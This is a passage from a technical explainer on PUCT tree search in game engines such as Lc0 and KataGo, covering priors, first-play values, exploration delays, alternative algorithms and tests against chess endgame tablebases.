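If the only visited move has a prior of 0.5, the reduction is 0.14. It approaches 0.2 as the total prior of the visited moves approaches 1. KataGo drops the reduction at the root when it adds random noise to the priors there, so thresholds from its training games do not apply to match play. Lc0's default reduction setting is 0.33. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a training system that also gives unvisited moves a reduced parent value.

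The next table compares these choices for a move with a prior of 0.001. It uses c = 1.25 and values on a scale from −1 to +1 throughout. It also assumes the leader has nearly all the visits, so the parent's value is close to the leader's.

| Starting value | Leader at +0.6 | Leader at 0 | Leader at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | 1,000 | about 50 |
| −1 | 1.6 million | 640,000 | 102,000 |
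| Parent's value − 0.2 | 26,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Parent's value − 0.33 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Starting unvisited moves at a value of zero makes the search narrow in winning positions and wide in losing ones. When the leading move has a value of +0.6, an unvisited move needs a bonus of more than 0.6 to overtake it. When the leading move is at −0.6, every unvisited move starts with an advantage of 0.6, so the search soon tries them all, however small their priors. Trying them all then takes about 50 simulations in a chess position with 35 legal moves and nearly 300 in a Go position with 250.

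*What the FPU?* (2024), a blog post about a self-play program for five in a row, describes this effect. The second player is at a disadvantage in that game, and on that player's turns, hundreds of moves had very few visits, usually one. The author estimates that, out of a total budget of 400 to 800 simulations, more than 200 went to implausible moves at half the positions in the tree.

Subtracting a reduction from the parent's value removes most of this dependence on who is winning, but the search still widens when the values of its first choices fall. *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* (2020), a forum thread, follows a Leela Zero search one simulation at a time. The network first gave White a 76% chance of winning. After the search tried White's two most likely replies, the starting value for untried replies was 52%. Both tried replies had higher values, and the next 20 simulations went to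 them. By simulation 22, the search had found good answers to both, and their values had fallen below the starting value. The search then tried a third move, which looked promising for four simulations, and moved on to a fourth at simulation 27.

The author of *What the FPU?* also looked for a more accurate starting value by fitting a line to about 100,000 self-play positions:

Q ≈ 0.7 · V + 0.4 · P − 0.2

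V is the value network's estimate for the parent position. For a move with a prior near zero, the formula predicts a value 0.38 below the parent's when V is +0.6, but only 0.02 below when V is −0.6. The drop is larger in a winning position because an unlikely move can throw away the win, while a losing position has less value to lose. The fixed reductions in KataGo and Lc0 are therefore reasonable averages, but too small for winning positions and too large for losing ones, at least in this game. The author points out that a more accurate starting value may not make the program stronger, because it could also reduce exploration.

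### The delay between discovery and takeover

At the moment of its first visit, a move's bonus is about equal to D. The visit halves that bonus. The search therefore returns to the move at once if the first evaluation is above the midpoint between the starting value and the leader's value. If the evaluation is below the midpoint, the move must wait until √N has grown enough to make up the shortfall:

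N for the second visit ≈ (2 · (leader's Q − first evaluation) / (c · P))²

A misleading first evaluation therefore takes many simulations to correct. If it merely equals the starting value, the second visit comes at four times the simulation count of the first, and another such result delays the third visit to nine times that count. With a prior of 0.001 and a D of 0.3, the first three visits come at about 57,600, 230,000 and 518,000 simulations. Czech and colleagues report that PUCT often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when that move's first evaluations are misleading.

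The program plays the most-visited move, so it does not switch immediately to a better move, even when that move's first evaluation is correct and high. If the search finds the better move at simulation N and the old leader has nearly N visits, the new move needs about N visits to overtake it. The program therefore plays a move found at 57,600 simulations only after about 115,000, and one found at 640,000 only after about 1.28 million.

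These figures assume that the new move gets every simulation after its discovery, which requires its Q to exceed the old leader's by more than the old leader's bonus. With c = 1.25, that bonus is about 1.8/√N at the takeover, or 0.007 in the first example. If the gap is smaller, the two moves share the simulations, and the takeover happens later, at the point given by the half-share formula.

A small value gap can delay a switch for a long time, even when the search has examined both moves thoroughly. In the forum discussion *Confirmation bias in neural nets?* by Uberdude, moha and iopq, one user complains that Leela Zero keeps its first choice after thousands of simulations although another move has a win rate 0.3 percentage points higher. For a low-prior move with c = 1.25, the half-share budget at a gap of 0.003 is about 690,000 simulations. With c a quarter as large, it would still be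 about 43,000. The user adds that programs without a policy network eventually switch to the slightly better move. This fits the formulas, because without a prior favoring the other move, the move with the higher value soon has slightly more visits.

CrazyAra shortens the delay by using Q in the final choice. It compares the two most-visited moves, and if the second has the higher Q, it adds this amount to the second move's share of the visits:

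2 · (difference in Q) · (leader's share)

With a difference of 0.3, the program chooses the second move once it has 40% as many visits as the leader. With a difference of 0.5 or more, it chooses that move as soon as it is the second most visited. In the earlier example where C turns out to be worth +0.9, the program would switch to C at simulation 27 instead of 31. A move must still collect enough visits to reach second place, which gives some protection against a single mistaken evaluation.

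### Rosin's PUCB and its guarantees

PUCB, the bandit formula that PUCT adapts, comes with mathematical guarantees about its treatment of unlikely moves. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, assumes that the gambler has advice about which arms are likely to be good. The advice gives each arm a weight M, and the weights sum to 1. Payoffs are between 0 and 1. On trial t, PUCB pulls the arm with the largest

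average payoff + √(3 · ln t / (2s)) − (2 / M) · √(ln t / t)

where s is the number of times the gambler has pulled that arm. Before an arm's first pull, PUCB sets its average payoff to 1, the best possible result, and omits the middle term. Only the last term, the penalty, depends on the advice, and it fades towards zero as the trials continue.

Rosin proves an upper limit on the expected regret over n trials:

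17 · √(n · ln n) / M*

where M* is the weight of the best arm. The older rule UCB1, which has no advice, has a worst-case limit that grows with √(K · n · ln n) for K arms. If we ignore the constants, PUCB has the better limit when M* exceeds 1/√K, or about 6% for 250 moves. With poor advice it can have the worse one. The constants also make the limit loose: since regret cannot exceed n, an M* of 0.1 makes it informative only after about 370,000 trials. Rosin says that the constant is not tight.

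By his Lemma 2, PUCB pulls at most 1.61 · √n / M* different arms in n trials. The proof shows that an arm with a weight of M*/(1.61 · √n) or less cannot get its first pull during those trials, because its penalty keeps its score below the best arm's. Since the weights sum to 1, this cutoff limits how many arms can be pulled. With 800 trials and an M* of 0.5, the cutoff is about 1.1% and at most 91 arms get a pull.

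The first-visit threshold gives PUCT a similar limit. A move needs a prior of at least D/(c · √N) to be tried, so while the difference stays at or above D, the search tries at most c · √N / D moves. At 800 simulations, this is about 36 moves when D is 1 and about 120 when D is 0.3. Under both rules, the maximum number of moves tried grows with the square root of the budget.

In the 2018 mailing-list exchange that Sheppard started, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, noted that AlphaGo Zero's formula keeps scaling the bonus by the prior "forever", whereas PUCB's penalty diminishes. He had tried both and found little difference in strength after tuning. Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, recalled that his colleague Chenjun Xiao first tried an additive term like Rosin's without success, then got good results from a bonus that used the prior as a multiplier but kept UCT's logarithm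 and square root. Müller knew of no systematic comparison of the forms and no principled argument for one over another.

PUCB can first try an arm later than PUCT does, even though PUCB's penalty fades. Suppose the leader has an average reward of 0.5 and another arm has a weight of 0.001. PUCB's penalty for that arm stays above 0.5 for more than 300 million trials, while PUCT with c = 1.25 and a starting value of 0 tries it after 160,000. However, Rosin does not recommend using probabilities directly as weights. If P is the probability that an arm is best, his limit is smallest when the weights are proportional to √P. In long runs, he also allows weights of exactly √P, without scaling them to sum to 1. An arm with P = 0.001 then has a weight of 0.032 and is first tried after about 190,000 trials, close to PUCT's figure.

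### Ways to reach neglected moves sooner

Taking the square root of the probabilities flattens them, and raising the policy temperature has a similar effect. Suppose a chess position has 34 alternatives to the leading move, each with a prior of 0.001. Lc0's default temperature of 1.36 raises each prior to about 0.005, and CrazyAra's 1.7 raises it to 0.011. With a D of 0.3 and c = 1.25, the threshold falls from 57,600 simulations to about 2,100 at Lc0's temperature and 480 at CrazyAra's.

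Flattening also raises the priors of bad moves. In this position, the combined prior of the alternatives rises from 3.4% to 18% at a temperature of 1.36 and to 37% at 1.7. In a long search, each bad alternative then receives about five and eleven times as many visits, respectively, which leaves fewer simulations to deepen the main line. In *Confirmation bias in neural nets?*, Uberdude writes that Go programs overlook moves just one step ahead because they explore too little, but that reading a ladder, a long forced chase, requires a deep search of a single line.

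Czech and colleagues instead give each simulation a 1% chance of leaving the usual path at a random depth, with depths near the root more likely, and trying the unvisited move with the highest prior. If half of these simulations branch at the root, the search tries one new root move every 200 simulations and needs about 6,800 simulations to try 34 moves. The prior determines only their order. When a simulation branches below the root, the program does not pass the result further up the tree, because a deliberately random choice would distort the averages there. A separate 1% of simulations does the same for checks, so the search soon examines every check near the root, even those with a low prior.

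In crazyhouse, a chess variant where players can return captured pieces to the board, random selection added about 100 Elo points at five seconds per move. The engine searched between 100,000 and 800,000 positions per move in those games. All of the paper's changes together added about 310 points in crazyhouse but only 69 in chess. Random selection provides only one evaluation of each move. If a move's prior is tiny, the search returns to it soon only if that evaluation is about as good as the leading move's value. The search can therefore still miss a sacrifice that looks bad until several moves later.

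Cazenave searched automatically for better exploration bonuses. His program generated every formula up to a certain length, kept the 99,571 that rise with the prior and fall with the visit count, and tested them on stored Go searches. The best formulas then played 800 games against ordinary PUCT at each budget. One formula he used at the root gives an unvisited move a bonus of P times the fourth root of N, while his tuned PUCT gives 0.2 · P · √N. The two bonuses are equal at N = 625, so the new formula explores unvisited moves more than tuned PUCT when N is smaller and less when N is larger.

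The match results follow the same pattern. The new formula won 53.1%, 52.0% and 53.4% of the games at 128, 256 and 512 simulations, but only 47.5% at 1,024. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the evidence for a reversal is weak. Cazenave attributes the drop partly to having ranked the formulas on searches of 128 to 512 simulations. In a long search, the fourth root would seriously handicap a move with a prior of 0.001, because the first-visit threshold would grow with the fourth power of D/P instead of the square.

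Another of his formulas applies only to positions with at most four visits, and it won between 52.9% and 55.3% of games at all four budgets. Its bonus shrinks rapidly with each visit to the position, so a low-prior move there is even less likely to be searched. The result suggests that, at these budgets, exploring less near the edge of the tree helped more than finding an occasional good move would have.

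### Candidate lists that omit the move

Some programs search only a short list of moves, so they never search a move outside it, however many simulations they run. Cazenave also tested a method that gives each candidate the same number of simulations, discards the worse half, and repeats until one move remains. With 64 simulations and the six highest-prior moves as candidates, it won 41.5% of its games against PUCT. When the comparison between candidates also included a small bonus based on the logarithm of the prior, it won 56.5%. The prior therefore helps to choose among the six candidates, and it alone excludes the seventh-ranked move.

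Each time the search adds a position, Sampled MuZero makes K random draws from the policy and considers only the moves that come up. Hubert and colleagues designed the method for problems with too many possible actions to list, such as controlling a robot with many joints, but also tested it on Go, which has 362 possible moves. With K = 50, the program was nearly as strong as a version that could consider every move, but it was weaker with K = 15 or 25.

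The chance that a move appears on the list at least once is 1 − (1 − P)^K. With K = 50 draws, this is over 99% for a prior of 0.1, 39% for 0.01 and 5% for 0.001. In the basic version, the search then replaces each move's prior with the fraction of draws it received. If a move with a prior of 0.001 is drawn once, its prior becomes 0.02. With D = 0.3 and c = 1.25, its first visit then comes after about 144 simulations instead of 57,600. In the roughly 95% of searches where the move is never drawn, it gets no visits, however long the search runs.

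Despite the Go result, the omitted moves may still matter in longer searches. The test games used 800 simulations per move, and at that number even ordinary PUCT would leave most of the 362 moves unvisited. Overall strength also depends mainly on typical positions, where the best move usually has a high prior. Hubert and colleagues mix random noise into the policy before drawing the candidate moves at the root, so that unlikely moves sometimes get onto the list. For searches with many more simulations than candidates, they suggest adding moves to the list as visits accumulate.

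## Why the prior keeps its influence deeper in the tree

At each position in the tree, the PUCT rule uses that position's own visit count for N, so *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* defines λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from the prior, separately for each position. After a million simulations, λ is very small at the root. Most positions below the root have only a few visits, and there the prior still determines which moves are selected.

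### Visits and λ by depth

Suppose every position has ten moves worth searching, and the search divides its visits evenly among them. Evaluating each position also takes one simulation, so a tree six moves deep takes 1,111,111 simulations. For c = 1.25, the table shows the value gap at which a better move with a very small prior reaches half the visits, and the smallest prior that gets a first visit when the leading move is 0.3 above the starting value.

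| Moves from the root | Positions | Visits to each | λ | Gap that overturns the prior | Smallest prior searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,111,111 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 10 | 111,111 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 100 | 11,111 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,111 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 111 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 7% |
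| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.25 | none tried yet | none tried yet |

In this tree, 90% of the positions have a single visit and 99% have at most 11. At a position with 11 visits, a better move needs an advantage of 0.75 to overcome the prior, more than a third of the range from −1 to +1. At a position with one visit, the next simulation takes the move with the highest prior.

Real searches divide visits less evenly. If each position on the main line gets 90% of the previous position's visits, the position twenty moves down still has about 135,000 visits, and backed-up values determine which moves are searched there too. But if the first two moves of a line each get 1% of the visits at their position, the line has about 111 visits left after those two moves.

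In AlphaZero and MuZero, c grows with a node's visit count, which narrows the difference in λ between levels near the root. In this tree, it raises λ to 0.005 at the root and from 0.012 to 0.016 two moves down. Further down, it has almost no effect.

### How a missed reply distorts the value at the root

The root's Q values average evaluations made at the ends of search paths, and the prior determined the last few moves of almost every path. A poor prior deeper in the tree can therefore make a root move's Q wrong.

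Suppose move A leads to position X. Against the opponent's usual replies, A is worth +0.3 to the program, but one reply, R, wins for the opponent. The policy network gives R a prior of 0.001. If unvisited replies start with a value estimate 0.3 below that of the leading reply, which is close to Lc0's default, the search first tries R only when X has about 57,600 visits.

After 10,000 simulations at the root, λ there is 0.0125, so the choice between A and an alternative, B, worth 0, depends on backed-up values. The program plays A because A's Q is +0.3, but the prior at X has made that Q too high by 1.3. Someone who calculated λ only at the root would attribute the mistake to the value network, even though it may never have evaluated the position after R.

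Finding R does not correct the average at once. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, derive the cost of the correction. If a move has n visits with an average of v, and every later simulation returns +1, the average reaches a target t after this many more visits:

n · (t − v) / (1 − t)

When every later simulation returns −1, a move's average falls from v to t after n · (v − t) / (1 + t) more visits. In the example, A needs about 17,300 more visits before its average falls from +0.3 to 0. By then it has about 75,000 visits, and B needs as many to overtake it. The program therefore keeps choosing A until the search reaches about 150,000 simulations, although a minimax search would have rejected A as soon as it had evaluated R.

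Ramanujan and colleagues measured such delays with UCT, which has no policy prior, on artificial games 20 moves deep with two moves at each position. At the root, one move won against best play and the other lost, but the losing move had better average results below it, so it looked more promising in a small sample. When the winning plan was short and the opponent's refutation of the wrong move was deep, the root's average took about 560 simulations to rise to 0.7 and stay there if early samples favored the right move, and 3,800 if they favored the wrong one.

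Short refutations are also common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 50 grandmaster games and found that 52% contained at least one position where minimax searches two and eight moves deep, counting each player's turn as one move, disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. Their UCT program, with GNU Chess's evaluation function and 50,000 simulations, was only about as strong as the two-move minimax search. AlphaZero later succeeded in chess while still averaging values, but it had a much better evaluation and a prior that kept most simulations away from bad replies.

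### Bad moves that the player would avoid

An average can also be too low, because it includes bad moves that the player would never choose. Frankston and Howard show this with a one-player, two-decision game. Going left at the root ends the game with a payoff of 1. Going right leads to a second decision, where left pays −3 and right pays 2. The best plan is to go right twice.

With even priors, a plain average over the second decision gives going right a value of (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5, so going left looks better. A search that gives most of its visits to the better second move gets close to the correct value of 2.

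Ordinary PUCT eventually makes going right the most-visited move, but how long this takes depends on which second move it tries first. In a hand calculation with c = 1 and a starting value of 0, the search makes its second visit to the right-hand side after about 20 simulations. If that visit reaches the payoff of 2, going right becomes the most-visited move after about 40 simulations. If it reaches −3, the average for going right drops to −1.5, and the search does not return until about simulation 230. Going right then becomes the most-visited move only after about 460. With even priors, a tie-break decides which case occurs. A prior that slightly favored the move leading to −3 would always cause the longer delay.

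Oren and colleagues try to remove such bad results from the average in Particle MCTS, a search that follows many paths at once. After evaluating the new positions, the program uses the results to recalculate how likely it would be to choose each path's last move. If the move turned out to be disastrous, its path counts for less in the average. In 9×9 Go with 128 search steps, this correction made the program stronger. It cannot help a search that follows one path at a time, because a single path always has the full weight.

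### Searching by the prior and choosing by value

Frankston and Howard's own algorithm, RMCTS, separates the division of simulations from the calculation of values. For a position with N simulations, it works as follows:

- It spends one simulation on a network call, which gives the position's priors and its value estimate.
- It divides the other N − 1 simulations among the moves in proportion to their priors, rounding at random where necessary.
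- It repeats this at each resulting position until the simulations run out or the game ends.
- It then works back up from the ends of the tree. At each position it applies the equal-score formula to the values from below, and uses the resulting shares to average those values.

The prior alone determines where the search explores. It also affects which action is chosen, because it enters the equal-score formula with weight λ, but that choice depends mostly on the values. The 2020 analysis that introduced this formula took its values from an ordinary PUCT search, whereas RMCTS also uses the formula to compute the values at every level.

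In the two-decision game with 1,003 simulations and c = 1, RMCTS gives 501 simulations to each first move. Of the 501 for going right, one goes to the network call and 250 go to each second move. The formula then gives the −3 a weight of only 0.4%, so the value of going right is about 1.98. The root values are 1 and 1.98, as in the earlier equal-score example, so going right gets a share of 98.4% even though half the simulations went to going left.

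RMCTS would also find the refutation R much sooner than PUCT. It gives a move with a prior of 0.001 its first simulation when the move's position has about 1,000, however bad the move's starting value is, whereas PUCT would not visit R until 57,600 simulations. If the evaluation after R is a certain win for the opponent, the formula immediately gives R a weight of 97%, and A's value falls from +0.3 to about −0.96. But a single mistaken evaluation would have the same effect. RMCTS also gives R only a thousandth of the simulations at X, however good R looks, so it examines R much less deeply than PUCT eventually would.

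RMCTS is fast because it knows in advance how many simulations each position will get. It can send all positions at the same depth to the graphics processor together, whereas PUCT must wait for one result before choosing the next path. Frankston and Howard measured these times for a search from a single position on a desktop computer:

| Game | PUCT, 256 simulations | RMCTS, 256 | PUCT, 2,048 simulations | RMCTS, 2,048 |
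|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 98 ms | 4.2 ms | 790 ms | 14 ms |
| Dots-and-Boxes | 93 ms | 6.7 ms | 730 ms | 10 ms |
| Connect-4 | 150 ms | 9.2 ms | 1,100 ms | 15 ms |

The advantage is smaller in training, where a PUCT program can also use the processor's full capacity by searching many games at once. With 64 positions in parallel and 256 simulations each, RMCTS was 3.7 to 8.2 times as fast as PUCT.

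Frankston and Howard gave both methods the same network and had them play 64 games of Othello at each setting. PUCT always ran 256 simulations. RMCTS lost by an average of 4.0 discs when it also ran 256, but won by an average of 7.2 when it ran 512. Even with 512, it took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 for PUCT. They also report that networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

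At these budgets, PUCT's ability to redirect simulations towards good moves was worth less than a doubling of the simulation count. The match results cover one game and have no error margins. The advantage of redirecting simulations probably grows in longer searches. If the best move has a prior of 0.5 at every position, RMCTS gives the position ten moves down the best line about 1,000 of a million simulations, while a PUCT search that sends 90% of simulations to the best move at each step gives it about 350,000. Frankston and Howard plan a version of RMCTS that repeats the search several times, each time shifting the division of simulations towards the previous round's choices.

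### Network value, backed-up value and true result

In such a program, "value" can mean the value network's estimate v, the search's average Q, or the true value, which is the result when both players play perfectly. These three can differ for the same move.

Q combines network values with true results, the scores that the rules give to finished games. If a fraction f of the simulations below a move ended in finished games, then

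Q = (1 − f) · (average network value) + f · (average true result)

In a small or nearly finished game, f rises as the tree grows, and control shifts from the network to the rules of the game. For example, if players fill the board one square at a time and eight squares are empty, there are at most 109,601 sequences of moves, including unfinished ones, so a search of a million simulations can reach every ending. Chess endgame searches can also reach a proved result.

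In large games, f stays near zero for most positions. Even the 4.8 million simulations of AlphaZero's match searches could not cover every sequence of five moves in chess or three in Go. PUCT follows a few lines much deeper, but most of them still end in network estimates.

Q can differ from the true value even when the search reaches the end of the game. In the two-decision game, every payoff is exact, yet the plain average was −0.5 for a move worth 2. Some programs, such as MCTS-Solver, therefore pass a proved win or loss up the tree without averaging it. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014), this is enough to handle shallow traps, even when random games supply the other evaluations. The paper's own method, implicit minimax backups, keeps a minimax value alongside the average and uses both to select moves. It made no significant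 difference in Chinese Checkers or the card game Hearts.

Go endgames show how far the backed-up value can be from the true one. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on 22 endgame problems for which an exact solver can identify every winning move. Most of the board is already settled in these problems, but a solution can take more than 60 moves, so the search often can't reach the end. The strong network chose a winning move in 58% of the original problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. Its success rate rose at first and then fell as the limit increased to 102,400 visits.

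In one problem, the policy gave a high prior to a losing move, and a longer search abandoned it. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a different losing move with a low prior. The only winning move's share of visits rose briefly and then fell. Backed-up values had come to outweigh the prior, as the PUCT calculation predicts, but those values were wrong. In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but replaced it with a losing one in a deeper search. Husna and Müller say this happened because the program could not distinguish the winning moves from the losing ones, since it estimated high winning chances for both.

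### What convergence proofs assume

Several theorems show that tree search approaches the correct value as simulations increase, but they depend on assumptions about the leaves, the positions where simulations end, and about exploration. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the original 2006 proof for UCT was incomplete. It assumed an independence between simulations that a tree does not have, because earlier results determine which path comes next. They prove a similar result for a search with a modified bonus and a fixed depth of H moves:

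error of the root's average value ≤ γ^H · ε + a term that shrinks like 1/√N

Here ε is the largest error of the value estimate at any position, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. More simulations shrink only the last term. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, up to 90% of ε can remain however long the search runs. Board games normally have no discount, and the theorem does not cover that case. But as γ approaches 1, the part that simulations cannot remove approaches ε. That part disappears if all the leaves are finished games, because the rules then give exact values.

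The formula gives an upper limit on the error, which can be much smaller if errors at different leaves cancel. How much they cancel depends on whether they are independent. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for problems with random outcomes and continuous actions, assuming that leaf estimates are independent and identically distributed. Repeated random playouts from a position satisfy this condition. A neural network, however, returns the same number each time it evaluates the same position, and Oren and colleagues point out that its errors at different positions may also be biased and correlated. If a network overvalues a certain kind of position, averaging its estimates over thousands of such positions does not remove the error.

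The theorem also uses a different exploration bonus from PUCT's. It is proportional to N^(1/4)/√n, which Shah and colleagues note is qualitatively similar to AlphaGo Zero's √N/n. Their search has no prior and tries every move at a position once before repeating any, whereas under PUCT a prior of 0.001 postpones a move's first visit. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also proves convergence with polynomial bonuses of this kind.

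PUCT itself can be extremely slow to find the best move in the worst case. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyze a game in which the player can stop or continue at each of 20 steps. Stopping pays 0.95 at the first step, 0.90 at the second and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end pays 1. Until the last step, continuing looks worse than stopping. To visit a position a given number of times, the search must visit the position above it roughly the square of that number of times, divided by a constant, and this squaring repeats at each level.

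With even priors and an exploration constant of 4, their formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search finds the payoff of 1. (The paper prints 2^2048, which comes from using natural logarithms where the formula needs base 2.) Listing every path would take about a million steps. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) attributes UCT's similar failure to a bonus that is too small early in the search for the score to be a true upper limit on a move's value. As a result, the search takes a very long time to return to good branches that look bad at first.

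Orseau and Munos assume that the program learns only from payoffs and has no useful policy or value network. A prior that favored continuing would shorten the search enormously, as would a value network that predicted the payoff. The result also doesn't apply to programs that never revisit a finished game.

More exploration does not always help. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, prove that UCT can make worse decisions with more search even when every leaf value is correct, if the exploration constant is large enough. This happens because UCT averages the values of the positions below each move. In a game with two moves at each position, where every wrong move turns a win into a loss, the right root move leads to a win and the wrong one to a loss. One level further down, all the positions below the right move are wins, compared with half of those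 below the wrong move. The difference halves again at every level, so ten levels below the root move it is less than 0.1 percentage points. A search that spreads its visits evenly over deep positions therefore gives the two moves nearly equal average values.

Nguyen and Ramanujan generated games 50 moves deep and searched them with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations, using estimated values at unfinished positions. When every wrong move lost, longer searches chose the right move less often at every exploration constant they tried. When 90% of wrong moves lost, longer searches did worse mainly with many legal moves and a large exploration constant, and at 50% the effect almost disappeared. These searches had no prior and chose the move with the highest Q, so the results do not transfer directly to PUCT. A prior that concentrates visits on good replies should reduce the problem, because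 fewer bad moves then enter the average. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring, in the intended application, how decision quality changes with the search budget before relying on longer searches.

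## Checking the calculation on chess endgames with known answers

The equal-score formula assumes that each move's backed-up value, Q, stays fixed. We can use a search log to measure how much Q changes. In chess endgames with up to seven pieces, we can also check whether it changes in the right direction, because endgame tablebases (databases of solved positions) give the result of every legal move under perfect play.

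### Reading a search log

Lc0's VerboseMoveStats option, off by default, prints P, Q, U and the visit count n for every legal move. It also prints V, the value network's estimate of the position after the move. Each printout covers one simulation budget, so we need several to plot Q, U, Q + U and n for the rival moves against the number of simulations.

The points on such a plot show one growing search only if the first 400 simulations of an 800-simulation search are the same as those of a search that stops at 400. Lc0 can choose different moves in repeated runs when it uses several threads, and its pruning depends on how many simulations are left. Setting the number of threads to 1 and the pruning factor to 0 removes both problems.

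We mark where the lines of two moves cross on the Q plot, because the other move has the higher evaluation from there. The Q + U lines usually run close together, and a move whose line stays slightly higher is gaining visits. The program changes its move where the n lines cross, which normally happens last.

At any single budget, the log also helps to say what decided the move:

- If a good move has no visits, its prior and the starting value excluded it.
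- If the most-visited move has a lower prior than its rival but a higher Q, the value estimate decided.
- If it has a higher prior and a lower Q, the prior is still holding it in place, or the search has changed its evaluation and the visits have not caught up.
- If it has both the higher prior and the higher Q, we can apply the equal-score formula twice, once with equal priors and once with equal values, and see which difference matters more.

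When a position is clearly won or lost, with Q above 0.8 or below −0.8, Lc0 adds a bonus of up to 0.03 to Q + U for winning sooner or losing later.

Visit counts can be informative even without the priors. *Anatomy of a blunder* (Sadler, 2021) examines a position from a computer championship in which Lc0 made a poor king move. In Sadler's own search of 64.2 million nodes, that move received 98.9% of the visits, and the move that the engine Stockfish preferred received about 0.1%. Sadler calls this tunnel vision, but 0.1% is still about 64,000 visits, so the prior had not excluded Stockfish's move. It received few visits because its backed-up value stayed lower. With Lc0's default constants and steady values, the formula for visits to a worse move implies that the prior of Stockfish's move was about a quarter of the gap between its value and the king move's, for example 0.026 for a gap of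 0.1.

### Mistakes with and without search

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Lc0 with perfect play in endgames with three and four pieces, counting the kings. They tested every won or drawn position in which the legal moves lead to different results, and treated mirror images as one position. They defined a mistake as a move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a winning move was correct even if it delayed the win.

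The experiments used Lc0 version 0.27 with one thread, no pruning and otherwise default settings. The strong network was the best of its generation up to May 2021, with a self-play rating of 3,062. The weak network, rated 1,717, came from the same generation after only 60 training updates. The "policy alone" player did not search and played the move with the highest prior.

Haque (2021), in a master's thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, gives the counts for longer searches as well. These are the strong network's mistakes in the four-piece endgames:

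| Endgame | Positions | Policy alone | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen vs. queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen vs. rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook vs. rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn vs. pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn vs. queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn vs. rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
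| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

With three pieces, the strong policy alone made five mistakes, all with a king and pawn against a king, and 400 simulations removed them.

400 simulations, half of what Lc0 used per move in training, eliminated 98.5% of the four-piece mistakes. Search removed a smaller share of the weak network's mistakes. Its policy alone made mistakes in about 2.06 million positions, a tenth of the total, and 1,600 simulations reduced that to about 80,000, still more than the strong policy made without search. The comparison does not show whether the weak network's priors or its values caused the remaining mistakes, because both come from the same network.

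The paper also has a table of separate error rates for won and drawn positions, but two of its rows do not fit the counts. For pawn against queen, the entries are fractions mislabeled as percentages, and the entry for won positions at 1,600 simulations should be 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10.07 × 10⁻⁶. The smaller number matches the four mistakes counted, and the thesis confirms it by giving its logarithm. For pawn against rook, the table gives the policy an error rate of 0.202% in won positions and 0.001% in drawn ones. The counts give an overall rate of 0.24%, which is impossible if both of those rates are right. The thesis repeats the row, so only the counts are usable for that endgame.

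Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by the number of turns to checkmate. In queen against rook, the policy made mistakes even close to mate, mostly at distances that few positions have. With 400 simulations, all the remaining mistakes were far from mate. Close to mate, the search can reach the end of the game, where true results replace the network's estimates.

### Four positions in detail

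The paper plots Q, U, Q + U and n for four positions. The table gives moves in standard chess notation, so Qg1 puts the queen on g1. Each value is the value network's estimate of the position after the move, on a scale from −1 to +1 from the point of view of the player who made it.

| Position | Move | True result | Policy prior | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Queen vs. queen | Qg1 | win | 0.0974 | 0.3477 |
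| | Qa1 | draw | 0.1065 | 0.0067 |
| 2. Pawn vs. rook | Kd3 | win | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| | Kd5 | win | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |
| | Kc3 | draw | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |
| 3. Queen vs. queen | Kb5 | win | 0.0728 | 0.2707 |
| | Kd6 | draw | 0.0702 | 0.2834 |
| 4. Pawn vs. pawn | d4 | win | 0.3563 | 0.1053 |
| | Kb3 | draw | 0.3480 | 0.1457 |

To predict when the value estimate takes over from the prior, we can put these values into the formula for two leading candidates, gap = λ · (difference in priors) / s, where s is the share of visits each has when their visit counts are equal. We use Lc0's current default for c, 1.75, but a somewhat different constant would not change the comparison.

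**In Position 1, a good value estimate overrides the prior.** Qa1 has the higher prior by 0.009, and Qg1 has the higher value by 0.341. Even if each move received only a tenth of the visits, the formula predicts that the value would outweigh the prior in less than one simulation, so Qg1 should lead almost as soon as the search has tried both moves. In the experiment, Qg1 became the best-evaluated move after a few simulations. Qa1 kept a higher exploration bonus throughout, but the difference was too small to matter.

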